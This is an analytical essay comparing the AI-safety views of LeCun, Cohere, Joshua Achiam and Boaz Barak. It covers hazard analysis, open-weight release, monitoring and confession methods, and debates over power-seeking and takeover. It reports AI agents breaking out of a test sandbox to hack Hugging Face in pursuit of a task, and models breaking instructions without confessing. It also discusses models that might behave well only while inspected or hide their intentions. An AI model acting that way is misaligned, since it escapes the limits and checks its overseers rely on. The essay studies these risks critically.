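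Aviation is a good model for failures that people survive and can investigate. After a crash, investigators can still find the cause and regulators can ground other aircraft. Refinement would not help if the first failure left nobody able to make corrections, which is the case Bengio and Russell feared. Aviation also became safe partly because regulators require evidence of safety before an aircraft carries passengers. LeCun seems to accept some of this for AI. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects safety to come from careful engineering and regulation, as with aeroplanes.

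### Open models at Meta

LeCun's influence is clearest in Meta's policy of releasing its models. He had made open publication a principle of the research laboratory. He told Fridman that having a few companies control the AI assistants through which people get their information was "a much bigger danger than everything else". In his Harvard slides, he called for open-source platforms that linguistic and cultural groups could adapt, and warned against regulating them out of existence.

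On 15 November 2022 Meta put online a demonstration of Galactica, a language model it had trained on scientific papers and reference works to help researchers summarise literature and write articles. Users soon got it to produce confident scientific nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space. Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days, though the model stayed available for download. LeCun complained that people had been casually misusing Galactica. Yet it failed just as his theory predicted, by producing fluent text that was not factual, and a few days of testing by hostile outsiders before the launch would probably have revealed the problem.

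Meta offered its next important model, LLaMA, to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked it within about a week. In July the company released Llama 2 for anyone to download and use commercially, although the licence required the largest technology companies to ask permission. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the final decisions, but LeCun was the most prominent advocate of open release.

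Open release lets outside researchers study a model and lets a small company or a government run it without depending on Meta. It also removes most of the defences against misuse in DeepMind's plan. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't restrict access, watch for suspicious use or recall it, and users can retrain it to remove its refusals. LeCun replied that the good guys' AI would police the bad guys'. That may work for spam, where the defender can filter millions of messages and a few failures do little harm, but it is less reassuring for biological weapons, where one successful attack could kill many people.

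Meta took such dangers more seriously in its later safety policy than its chief scientist's public statements might suggest. Its Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, is one of twelve company policies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and covers catastrophic cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of the framework's threat scenarios, Meta says it will not release the model until it has reduced the risk. If a model would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta cannot prevent it, the company says it will stop development. The framework limited the openness LeCun favoured, but it was compatible with his view of takeover because it did not treat an AI escaping human control as a separate category of risk. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose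 to open-source as it pursued superintelligence.

### LeCun after Meta

LeCun told Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he raised about $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs, which is developing world models. In an April talk, he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). In June he warned that AI companies faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). He may be right, but he now has a financial interest in language models failing, and their makers have the opposite interest.

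LeCun's forecasts vary. Digital Watch reports that he thought human-level AI possible within five to ten years, using designs other than language models. *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that when someone at a Delhi summit in February 2026 asked him whether superintelligence would arrive soon, he answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime. Superintelligence would be more advanced than human-level AI, so the two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other. But if the shorter one is right, his guardrails may have to work within a decade.

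In a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, LeCun had called warnings about deceptive AI exaggerated. According to The Decoder, he thinks danger arises only if systems become autonomous. His views on safety were tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun blamed poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He considered such incidents "totally preventable", and called it "incredibly destructive" for Amodei and Altman to warn that AI could kill everyone.

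LeCun's explanation is plausible, and an agent that breaks out of a poorly secured sandbox to finish its task has not shown a drive to dominate anyone. But Russell's robot was also doing what people had asked. In 2019 LeCun assumed that people clever enough to build powerful AI would include the safeguards. In 2024 he proposed in his slides to solve alignment through "trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems", but the incident is evidence that a leading company can get the sandbox wrong.

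A deeper problem with his reassurance about language models is that it depends on their staying weak. He wrote in the Harvard slides that they "are not controllable", but he was calm about them because he thought they were too limited to be dangerous. If they become powerful and he is right that they can't be controlled, they would be roughly what the alarmed researchers fear. In Seoul he said instead that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He also maintained that today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that no all-powerful system will appear suddenly because progress comes gradually in separate fields. DeepMind's safety plan also depends on the assumption that progress will be gradual.

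### Cohere sets catastrophic risks aside

Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, co-wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. His co-founder Frosst worked with Hinton at Google. In 2023 Gomez told the *Guardian* that existential risk was not a productive subject for public policy. In 2025 Frosst told the *New York Times* that current technology was not enough to reach AGI, because predicting the next word or pixel is very different from what people do. Like LeCun, they doubt that language models will become human-level minds, but their company sells them for narrower work, such as customer support and searching company documents.

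Their company's safety policy follows the same reasoning. Announcing it in February 2025, Cohere (2025) wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks". The policy itself, *The Cohere Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, in which Cohere (2025) set out its methods, is a form of *hazard analysis*, the engineering practice of listing what can go wrong with a system, how badly and how often, before anyone uses it. It separates malicious use from harmful output in ordinary use, and rates examples by how likely and how severe they would be inside a business:

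| Possible harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising CVs for a hiring manager | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing software that handles company data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Misusing a writing assistant | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Writing code for a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

The ratings depend on the setting, and Cohere notes that a public chatbot would carry different risks. Ratings tied to a setting are more useful to a bank than a general promise to be safe. The framework also treats excessive refusal as a possible harm. For example, a model that declines to summarise CVs in languages other than English may disadvantage the applicants who wrote them. Before major releases, Cohere pays outside specialists to try to break into its systems.

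Cohere sets aside nuclear and radiological weapons, self-replication and models that act or do research autonomously. It accepts that these risks may be possible but argues that studies of them often lack a clear *threat model*, a specific, step-by-step account of how a harm would come about. It says research on biological weapons looked at whether a model supplies information but not at the other steps an attacker would need, and did not systematically compare models with an internet search. These were reasonable criticisms of the research, but they are weaker grounds for leaving a risk out, because poor evidence for a danger doesn't show that the danger is absent, and a company that builds models is well placed to run the missing experiments.

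The rule for launching a model has a similar gap. Cohere considers a model acceptable if tests show "no significant regressions" from the previous one, and its chief scientist makes the final decision. If testers ignored any drop below 2%, ten releases in a row could pass even though the last scored about 16% lower than the first. More seriously, a model can match its predecessor on every existing safety test while gaining a dangerous ability that none of them measure.

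The low ratings for malware and abuse material are also based on the assumption that an employer controls how its staff use the model. When customers run the model on their own machines, Cohere cannot see how they use it and relies on them to monitor that use. And Cohere has published the weights of some models for researchers to download, which puts those models outside any employer's control.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%, and the highest score, Anthropic's, was only 34%. The study assessed how companies manage catastrophic risks, so a company that had decided not to address them was bound to do badly, and the score is weak evidence of whether Cohere's customers are safe. It does raise the question of whether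 Cohere kept the promise it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where it and other developers agreed to define the level at which severe risks would become intolerable. Cohere presented its framework as part of that commitment, but the framework compares each model with the last one, which does not define such a level.

Cohere's own principle would now require a broader policy. The framework covers only risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", and the company promised to update it. Harm from autonomous systems has met that description since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The framework already lists "excessive agency", giving a model more freedom to act than it needs, as a deployment risk. Cohere has sold software agents to businesses since 2025, so it has a practical reason to test for that risk even if its founders are right about AGI.

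## Joshua Achiam at OpenAI: safety as ordinary engineering

Cohere left catastrophic risks out of its hazard analysis. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI for almost nine years, thought developers should apply hazard analysis and other standard engineering practices to those risks too. He considers existential risk real but unlikely, and has argued with both people who forecast doom and people who see nothing to worry about.

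Achiam joined OpenAI as an intern in September 2017 and became a full-time employee that December. His early research was on safe exploration, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In 2018 Elon Musk, who was leaving OpenAI's board, told the staff that he wanted to go his own way and build AGI faster. Achiam told him that a race for AGI was an "unsafe proposition", and Musk called him a jackass. At the next staff meeting his colleagues gave him a small trophy of a golden jackass, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Achiam told this story in court in May 2026, as Piedmont Exedra reported.

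### Real but unlikely

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and is far more worried about it than Achiam is, collected Achiam's public remarks in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* (2024). Mowshowitz had earlier misread one of them as a denial that AGI could be dangerous, and Achiam checked the new article for major errors. In the best-known remark, from 2022, Achiam put the chance that everyone would be dead within ten years at about one in a million. For the next 100 years, he said only that the chance was "much less than 100%".

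The first estimate covers only human extinction by about 2032. It leaves out a takeover with survivors and a loss of control before 2032 that kills everyone later. Achiam also found it moderately plausible that humanity would gradually turn into something else, and he worried that a helpful, aligned AGI might solve a scientific problem and so enable people to build a superweapon. He scorned only one scenario, in which AGI immediately and intentionally kills everyone, and wrote that anyone who gave it a chance of 5% to 10% or more was "absolutely not thinking clearly". Krakovna and Turner at DeepMind put the chance of extinction at about that level, though neither limits the estimate to immediate and deliberate killing.

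He doubted forecasts of doom partly because he expected AI to improve more slowly than they assumed. In November 2022 he called the timelines and probabilities he was hearing "way, way out of connection to reality". The following April he said that a *hard takeoff*, in which AI goes very quickly from human level to far beyond it, was extremely unlikely and largely ruled out on physical grounds. Mowshowitz pointed out in 2024 that many people who had worked at OpenAI, including Altman, now gave timelines of the kind Achiam had dismissed.

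But Achiam took the risk seriously. He thought the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" was probably true, meaning that some inventions would, by default, devastate the civilisation that made them. In March 2024 he wrote that "total doomerism is baseless", but he also thought the debate had swung too far towards complacency. He called unconcerned optimism "jarring and indefensible", especially when people cited LeCun to justify it.

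### Do most goals lead to power-seeking?

In March 2023 Achiam challenged the claim that instrumental convergence is inevitable. He argued that for any goal of the form "make X happen", one can write a more detailed goal, "make X happen by means of these actions". Russell's coffee robot had a goal of the first kind, which gave it a reason to disable the person near its off switch. If its goal were instead to fetch the coffee by walking to the counter, paying and walking back, disabling the person would not help achieve it, because that is not one of the listed actions.

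Every broad goal has vastly many of these detailed versions, so Achiam argued that nobody knows whether most possible goals lead to power-seeking. The ones that do might even be a set of *measure zero*, which means that a goal picked at random has zero probability of being one of them. If so, an AI whose goal differed slightly from the intended one would almost surely not seek power. Achiam did not claim to know that this was true, but he objected to people treating instrumental convergence as "an assumption that requires no proof" when so much depended on it.

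Mowshowitz accepted that such detailed goals exist, but thought the idea that power-seeking has measure zero among the goals people would plausibly give an AI was absurd. People spend much of their lives on things they want only as a means to something else.

A more basic problem with counting goals is that the number of possible detailed goals matters less than which goals developers and customers choose and which ones training produces. Someone who could list every action in advance would hardly need an AI that plans. Companies pay for agents to work out the actions, so they mostly assign them broad goals.

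Achiam was still right to ask for evidence, and there is now some. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they sought access because it helped with their task, which is the kind of subgoal that instrumental convergence predicts. Even if the agents did not want lasting power, the incident makes measure zero look much less likely for the tasks that companies actually assign.

### Power that nobody has to seize

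Many accounts of AI risk describe a system that takes power by trickery or force. Achiam thought these accounts had a major gap, because AI "won't have to take what it is given freely". Companies want AI to make increasingly complex decisions with little human oversight. In 2023 the entrepreneur Joshua Browder gave an AI agent access to his bank account, credit report and email, and reported that he was $217.85 better off so far.

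Achiam concluded that any safety strategy that relied on keeping power away from AI was "dead on arrival". He argued that researchers should instead study the specific decisions that AI will make. He considered "how do we detect power-seeking?" too general to be useful. He preferred to ask how an AI can make financial decisions without risking enormous losses, how its operators can limit what it spends on its own computing and retraining, and how they can keep it from favouring one side in politics. In each field, researchers would need to collect data, model how the decisions work and define limits precisely enough to train an AI on them. The second question is a test for power-seeking in a particular job, so the two approaches overlap more than he suggested.

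Achiam's other conclusion was less convincing. Because people give AI resources willingly, he saw no competition for resources and therefore little risk from one, although accidents and human malice could still cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replied that experiments like Browder's are how such a competition would begin. If everyone gives an agent money and tells it to make more, the agents will compete with one another, and people who keep making their own decisions will fall behind. Mowshowitz also doubted that customers would be satisfied with narrow, well-defined systems when they want a general agent that can take on vague tasks.

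This last objection follows from what Achiam himself said about the market. As people hand over decisions more freely, they are likely to specify each one less carefully. His observation about power therefore weakens his argument about goals, which depends on the goals spelling out which actions are permitted.

### One hazard from start to finish

In 2021 Achiam wrote that if AI developers adopted the safety practices common in other engineering fields, "we'll get there". He counted himself among the people concerned about existential risk, but thought their wholesale rejection of those practices was one of the dumbest mistakes a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made.

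*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), by Khlaaf, Mishkin, Achiam and two others, showed how one such practice could work at OpenAI. They studied Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code, and first tested its abilities because the possible harms depend on them. Codex could handle two or three related variables but performed poorly with four or more, and it could not design a program made of several modules.

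They then looked for hazards in six areas, including how people would apply the model, whether it did what users intended, and its economic and environmental effects. They gave each hazard a severity and a likelihood, which together determined what the company should do:

| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Stop | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review |
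| Critical (2) | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review |
| Major (3) | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review |
| Minor (4) | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

One of their examples concerns a programmer who uses Copilot, a coding assistant built on Codex, to improve some existing software.

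1. *Cause.* The programmer's code already contains a bug, perhaps a subtle one. Copilot continues the code and adds further defects. Khlaaf and colleagues class this as an alignment hazard, because the programmer wanted code that works.
2. *Severity.* The finished software is insecure and puts its users' privacy at risk. They rate this as critical, a level that includes serious errors affecting many people.
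3. *Likelihood.* They rate it as probable. The combination, 2B, means that the company should stop and fix the problem immediately.
4. *Mitigation.* The company can scan the code with security tools, train the model not to make malicious suggestions and document its limitations. These measures make the hazard less frequent but no less harmful when it does occur, so the rating falls to 2C, and senior managers must decide whether to accept what remains.
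5. *Verification.* Testers try to provoke the failure, and people judge whether the model is doing what users intended.

This procedure forces a company to say who could be hurt, how, and what would make the company stop. But it is less precise than it looks, because Khlaaf and colleagues often had no data to calculate probabilities and said it was an open question how much each measure reduces a risk. In the Copilot example, the company must stop if a hazard is judged "probable", but its managers may carry on if the hazard is judged to have fallen to "occasional".

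The same table can cover extreme risks without anyone having to agree on p(doom). One entry describes malicious groups using Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems that kill people. Khlaaf and colleagues rated it 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could not write anything so complex. If a repeat of the analysis for a later model found that the likelihood had risen to "remote", senior managers would have to decide whether to proceed, and if it had risen to "occasional", the company would have to stop.

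The scale has a serious gap at the top. "Catastrophic" already includes a single death, so an improbable fatal accident and an improbable human extinction would get the same rating. To use the method for existential risk, a company would need at least one more severity level, with much stricter limits on likelihood.

### Who decides what is safe enough?

Heidy Khlaaf, the critic of DeepMind's safety plan, is a safety engineer and was one of the paper's two primary authors. She left OpenAI in 2021 and is now at the AI Now Institute. She accuses AI companies of using the language of safety engineering without its discipline. Khlaaf and West (2025) call this "safety revisionism" in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that companies have removed the substance from terms such as "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and "safety case" (a structured,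 evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use).

They argue that calling a system safe means little without a *risk threshold*, the level of risk above which somebody must act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed some of the first methods for setting one. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, about the risk that people accept in everyday life. He also thought that in a democracy experts should only measure the risk and leave the public and its representatives to decide whether to accept it.

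No such threshold exists for AI, so companies set their own. By this standard, the 2022 paper has the flaw that Khlaaf now criticises, because its table lets a company's own managers accept risks to other people. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) found that the language leading AI companies use to write about safety helps build authority and legitimacy. Analysing public documents can't establish whether the engineering behind them is good, but outside inspectors could. After OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment, Khlaaf noted that the makers of nuclear and aircraft systems also have trade secrets but still give outsiders access, according to AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*.

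Khlaaf and Achiam both want AI developers to learn from older industries, but they disagree about existential risk. Khlaaf and West consider it speculative, and argue that AI companies and safety organisations use it, along with talk of an arms race with China, to justify rushing AI into the armed forces. In November 2026 Khlaaf was still distinguishing real safety concerns from what the AI Now Institute called "unsubstantiated extinction claims". Her case for public thresholds doesn't depend on existential risk being speculative. Many people who fear extinction want to slow AI down, and a threshold agreed by the public could cover extinction as well as accidents.

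### How sure can anyone be of one in a million?

Mowshowitz found Achiam's estimate alarming because he could not see how anyone's chance of being wrong about the whole subject could be as low as one in a million. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose Achiam is 99% sure of his view of AI, which gives a risk of one in a million, and allows a 1% chance that a more pessimistic view is right, on which the risk is 10%. Then

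Risk = (0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.001

The total is about one in 1,000, a thousand times his estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that he is mistaken. To reduce that part to one in a million, he would have to be 99.999% sure that the pessimistic view is wrong.

A risk of one in a million over ten years is about one in ten million a year for each person, a thousandth of the limit Starr proposed for nuclear power. A risk of one in 1,000 over ten years is at the limit, even before allowing for how much worse it would be for everyone to die at once. So a small doubt about Achiam's reasoning is enough to raise the estimated risk from negligible to a level that a nuclear regulator might refuse.

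The best defence of the estimate is that it is narrow. For everyone to be dead by about 2032, AGI would have to arrive, escape control and kill every person within ten years. Even someone who thinks a takeover fairly likely could give this a very low probability, and Mowshowitz conceded that the figure was "less crazy" when read this way. But its narrowness also makes the estimate less useful for judging existential risk as a whole, for which Achiam gave no number.

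Mowshowitz had a related objection to Achiam's advice to discuss the likelihood of particular scenarios. He thought that in practice this leads people to assume things will turn out well unless someone has described in detail how they won't. Hazard analysis has the same weakness, since it can rate only the hazards on its list.

He also disagreed that ordinary safety practices would be enough. He called them necessary, and better than what AI companies were doing, but thought the dangers of AI were too different for them to succeed on their own. One difference is that an AI, unlike a bridge, might recognise an inspection and behave better during it. In the last step of the Copilot example, such an AI could pass every check and still produce the same defects for real users. The rating would then fall from 2B to 2C without any reduction in the danger.

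Achiam's side has a good reply to this too, which is that engineers can add new checks as they need them. Khlaaf and colleagues had to invent new categories of harm because the existing ones did not fit language models. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* argues that safety engineering has always grown this way, and cites aviation, as LeCun does. If engineers properly build limits on what a system can access, those limits also don't depend on the system's honesty. Following standard practice doesn't guarantee that every system can be made safe, and one of the possible results in the table is "stop". Mowshowitz himself conceded that ordinary practices might reveal a problem serious enough to make a company halt.

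Like LeCun's comparison with aviation, that reply works only if early failures are survivable. It also requires the company to follow its own table. Engineers can't do much by themselves to ensure that it does, and Achiam's career shows how little power an adviser may have to do so.

### Influence without a veto

In September 2024 Altman put Achiam in charge of a new mission alignment team, which had six or seven members. According to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, the team helped explain OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, and was meant to ensure that the company's internal operations matched that mission. Mowshowitz at first confused its work with technical alignment, for which it was not responsible. Achiam came to describe his role as something like a "public advocate".

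In October 2025 he used that role to criticise his employer. While defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI had subpoenaed several of its critics. One was Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a non-profit with three full-time employees. Encode had worked on SB 53, a California law that requires leading AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reported that Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had supported Musk in court, that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode, and that subpoenas were a standard way to find out.

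Kwon published the list of documents OpenAI had demanded, and Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reproduced it in *OpenAI #15*. The list covered everything Encode had about SB 53 and its possible effect on OpenAI, whether or not Musk was involved. Kwon called such wording standard and said lawyers on each side normally negotiate it down. That may be true, but it is a weak defence of sending the demand to three people while legislators were still debating the bill.

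Achiam wrote, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", that the subpoenas did not seem great. He said OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He thought that dangerous misuse of power comes from many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges, which is also how safety engineers explain many accidents. Kwon kept defending the subpoenas, and there is no sign that Achiam's protest changed the company's legal tactics. Achiam kept his job, which may have encouraged other employees to speak.

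Four months later, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's staff to other groups. OpenAI said they were still doing similar work. Achiam became chief futurist, studying how AI would change the world. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, a report in the Chinese business press, describes this as a nominal post that cost him the power to review products before launch. But the team was small and mainly explained and promoted the company's mission, so it probably had little power over launches.

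Achiam remained loyal to OpenAI in public, and when he testified for it in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, he called the company deeply committed to safety. Piedmont Exedra reported that he agreed under cross-examination that his stake in OpenAI had been worth more than $10 million. That stake is a reason to discount his praise and to take his criticism more seriously, since he had a lot to lose by making it.

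In July 2026 Achiam announced that he was leaving OpenAI. His last day was to be 24 July, less than six months after he became chief futurist, according to 智东西's *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026). He gave no specific reason, but 吕 reported him as saying that he had thought about it for a long time and that, now the whole world knew what AI could do, he could pursue the same mission outside a leading laboratory. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists his exit among several from the company's safety and alignment teams that summer.

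Achiam does not appear to have published a new figure to replace one in a million. In July 2023 he called the existential risk from AGI "nonnegligible", which is hard to square with one in a million unless he had a longer period or a broader range of disasters in mind. Faster progress alone would not have required a much higher figure. Even if he had given AGI only a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2032, becoming certain of it would raise his estimate only to one in 100,000. To reach the figures that Krakovna and Turner give, he would also have to change his mind about what AGI would do, and he gave no hint of that in his farewell message. He still believed that humanity could reach a future of peace and unprecedented prosperity.

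## Boaz Barak at OpenAI: fast progress without expecting doom

Unlike Achiam, who rejected forecasts of doom partly because he expected AI to improve slowly, Boaz Barak rejects them while expecting fast progress. Barak is a Harvard computer scientist who works on OpenAI's alignment team. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak (2025) predicted that AI's technical abilities would reach "AGI level" within two to four years and surpass people's in more and more areas over a similar period, though he thought the economic effects would take much longer. In *AI Is a Meteor. Don't Be a Dinosaur*, Barak (May 2026) urged students to adapt, having found that many at Harvard used only the university's chatbot and not coding agents. A longtime admirer of his work replied that the essay was tone-deaf and perhaps dangerous.

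### Why safety needs its own effort

In *Six Thoughts*, Barak deliberately stated his claims without hedging. The first is that safety won't take care of itself. Customers won't trust an unsafe system with important work, so companies have some reason to make AI safe, but he thinks markets and institutions adapt too slowly. His example is aviation, which LeCun cites as reassurance. Airlines now have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but they took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled roughly a hundredfold. AI developers may have only a decade, and they can't judge success by a single outcome such as a safe landing.

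Barak doesn't expect an AI scientist to solve the problem either. Some researchers hope to build an AI that is expert at AI research, have it solve alignment, and only then release powerful agents. Barak doubts that there will be a gap between those steps, because abilities improve unevenly and many competing companies deploy models while still developing better ones. By the time an AI outdoes the best safety researchers, people will already be using AI where it can do great harm. He also expects safety to come from many partial defences, which take years to install. Experts knew in 1996 that MD5, a method of checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses, yet many systems still used it in 2020. He therefore wants developers to spend a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power on safety at all times. One reader objected that an AI scientist could have many insights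 instead of one. It could, but developers would still lack the time to put them into practice.

### Obedience before love of humanity

Barak defines alignment as "robust reasonable compliance". An aligned system follows its written rules to the letter when they are clear, and otherwise does what ordinary people, such as a jury, would find reasonable. It also keeps to the rules when an attacker has written some of the text it reads. He distrusts systems that derive everything from one principle, such as love of humanity, because they might decide that a benevolent AI dictatorship is best for us. He admits that nobody yet knows how to make compliance reliable enough for high-stakes work.

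Barak accepts that this approach has a drawback, because his ideal AI would not overrule its chain of command as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false, and may have prevented a nuclear war by not reporting it as real.

In the comments on *Six Thoughts*, one reader cited an experiment in which a model trained on the single principle "do what's best for humanity" turned out about as harmless as one trained on many specific rules. Barak answered that he wants models to care about people, but to act on that care only in situations the rules don't cover. Another reader worried about who writes the rules, since a few people in charge of the leading AI could make it serve only them. Barak has no technical answer to this, and he concedes that someone could write a specification that amounts to "do maximum harm". He relies on other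 AI systems to contain the result.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, works much the same way. It ranks OpenAI's rules above the instructions of a business that builds on the model, and the business's instructions above the user's. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the top-level, or "root", rules. In a 2026 comment, Barak described following this ranking as part of doing what people intend, so a model that refuses a user's dangerous request is obeying a higher instruction. He added that models also need good values because no set of rules can cover every case. OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024, eight months before his essay, so he was defending an approach the company had already chosen.

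### Alarms, confessions and interpretability

Barak thinks detecting misuse matters more than making models refuse harmful requests, which is the aim of most work against misuse. He quotes a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who used to say that an alarm protects a house from burglars better than a lock does. If a model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 20, someone who rephrases the request 50 times has a 92% chance of getting an answer. But if an attacker needs to make 50 requests, a monitor that flags only one suspicious request in 20 has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of them.

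These figures assume that attempts are independent. An attacker can improve the odds by spreading requests over many accounts, and developers cannot monitor a model that people have downloaded. Barak also warned that monitoring could help governments watch and control everyone, and he returned to this danger in an essay on surveillance and the Pentagon.

OpenAI's work on confessions tries to detect a model's misconduct by having the model report it. After answering, the model writes a second text saying whether it followed its instructions, and training rewards that text only for honesty. A model that has cheated therefore loses nothing by admitting it. In OpenAI's tests, which were meant to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. *Why We Are Excited About Confession!* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the method's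 limits as well as its promise. A confession comes too late to prevent the misconduct, and a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. A model with a secret plan would also have a reason to lie, and that is the case that worries people who forecast doom.

Barak expects less from interpretability than DeepMind's alignment team did, and calls it neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. He points out that people already control companies and large programs without fully understanding them, by holding them to laws, contracts and specifications. He suspects that the workings of a neural network are messy, so an explanation simple enough for people to follow will sometimes be wrong. He would still use interpretability for diagnosis, such as finding out which of two training methods produces more deception. The comparison with companies is weak, though, because, as one reader noted,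 governments learned to control companies over a long history, and each company's limited power makes this easier.

### Surviving an unaligned superintelligence

The most contentious of the six claims is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. Barak's example is North Korea, which is poor and isolated today but might have ruled the world if it had existed 200 years ago with its nuclear weapons. He concludes that the damage a hostile system can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He agrees that humanity would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy us.

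He treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence, and divides it among attackers, defenders and everyone else. If stopping one unit of attack takes *k* units of defence, his condition for safety is roughly

defenders' computing power > *k* × attackers' computing power

Barak argues that *k* is finite, and that the largest attacks are disproportionately hard to carry out. He wants defenders to have the kind of advantage the United States has over North Korea, which is much larger than its advantage over Russia's nuclear forces. To use invented figures, suppose the world uses 10% of its computing power for defence. Hostile systems must then control less than 1% of the total if *k* is 10, and less than 0.1% if *k* is 100.

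Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, tested this with mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of life's usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. He thought about 50 experts with ten years and plenty of money could build them as a weapon. Barak replied that 5,000 experts working on defence would have "a good shot" at stopping 50 attackers. Greenblatt thought *k* could be well over 100 for mirror bacteria, because even if factories made enough mirror antibiotics for people, most large plants would still die. Barak said he was not a biologist, and another reader doubted anyone could build such a weapon.

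The defenders would also have to stop every dangerous technology, and a century's worth of inventions might arrive in five years. If there were ten dangerous technologies and the defenders had an independent 95% chance of stopping each, their chance of stopping all ten would be only about 60%.

Barak's condition can fail even if *k* is small. Many AI systems may be copies of one model or come from companies that train them in similar ways, so a single flaw could make the defenders hostile too. One project could also get so far ahead that no other system could restrain it. A reader who feared this added that misaligned systems are easier to build, so careful companies will fall behind. Barak expects the market to favour alignment, because a system that ignores its instructions is less useful. But a system that was only pretending to be aligned would be just as useful until it turned on its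 owners.

Barak rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which Achiam thought was probably true. One of his reasons is that governments quickly imposed harsh restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. That reason is weakened by his complaint a year later that governments were doing little to prepare for AI. Survival is also a low standard, and Barak agreed with Greenblatt that defeating a hostile AI after it had killed 90% of us would be little comfort. Barak's claim is somewhat reassuring if a few systems are misaligned, but very little if alignment fails in general.

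### One chance or many?

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an almost total ban on AI development. In *A Non-Review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Barak (2025) praised them for being honest about what they feared and wanted. He shared their view that good intentions and market incentives won't make AI safe. He objected mainly to their binary thinking. Yudkowsky's old claim that alignment must work on the first try that matters assumes a sharp line between the time before AI can kill everyone and the time after.

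Barak expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and given more responsibility. If they are becoming dangerous, he thinks their failures will grow gradually and people will notice them well before one could kill everybody. He also expects society to be using AI to defend itself. He finds it hard to believe that a model would hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

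Yudkowsky replied that, however gradual the progress, developers at some point move from failures they can learn from to one that kills the observer. The book's online supplement compares testing AI before that point to testing whether a co-worker called Bob would be a safe dictator of the country by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour proves little. Barak answered that there would be many Bobs, working as interns, then managers, then perhaps real mayors, and that all of them would have to seem perfectly helpful until the last day.

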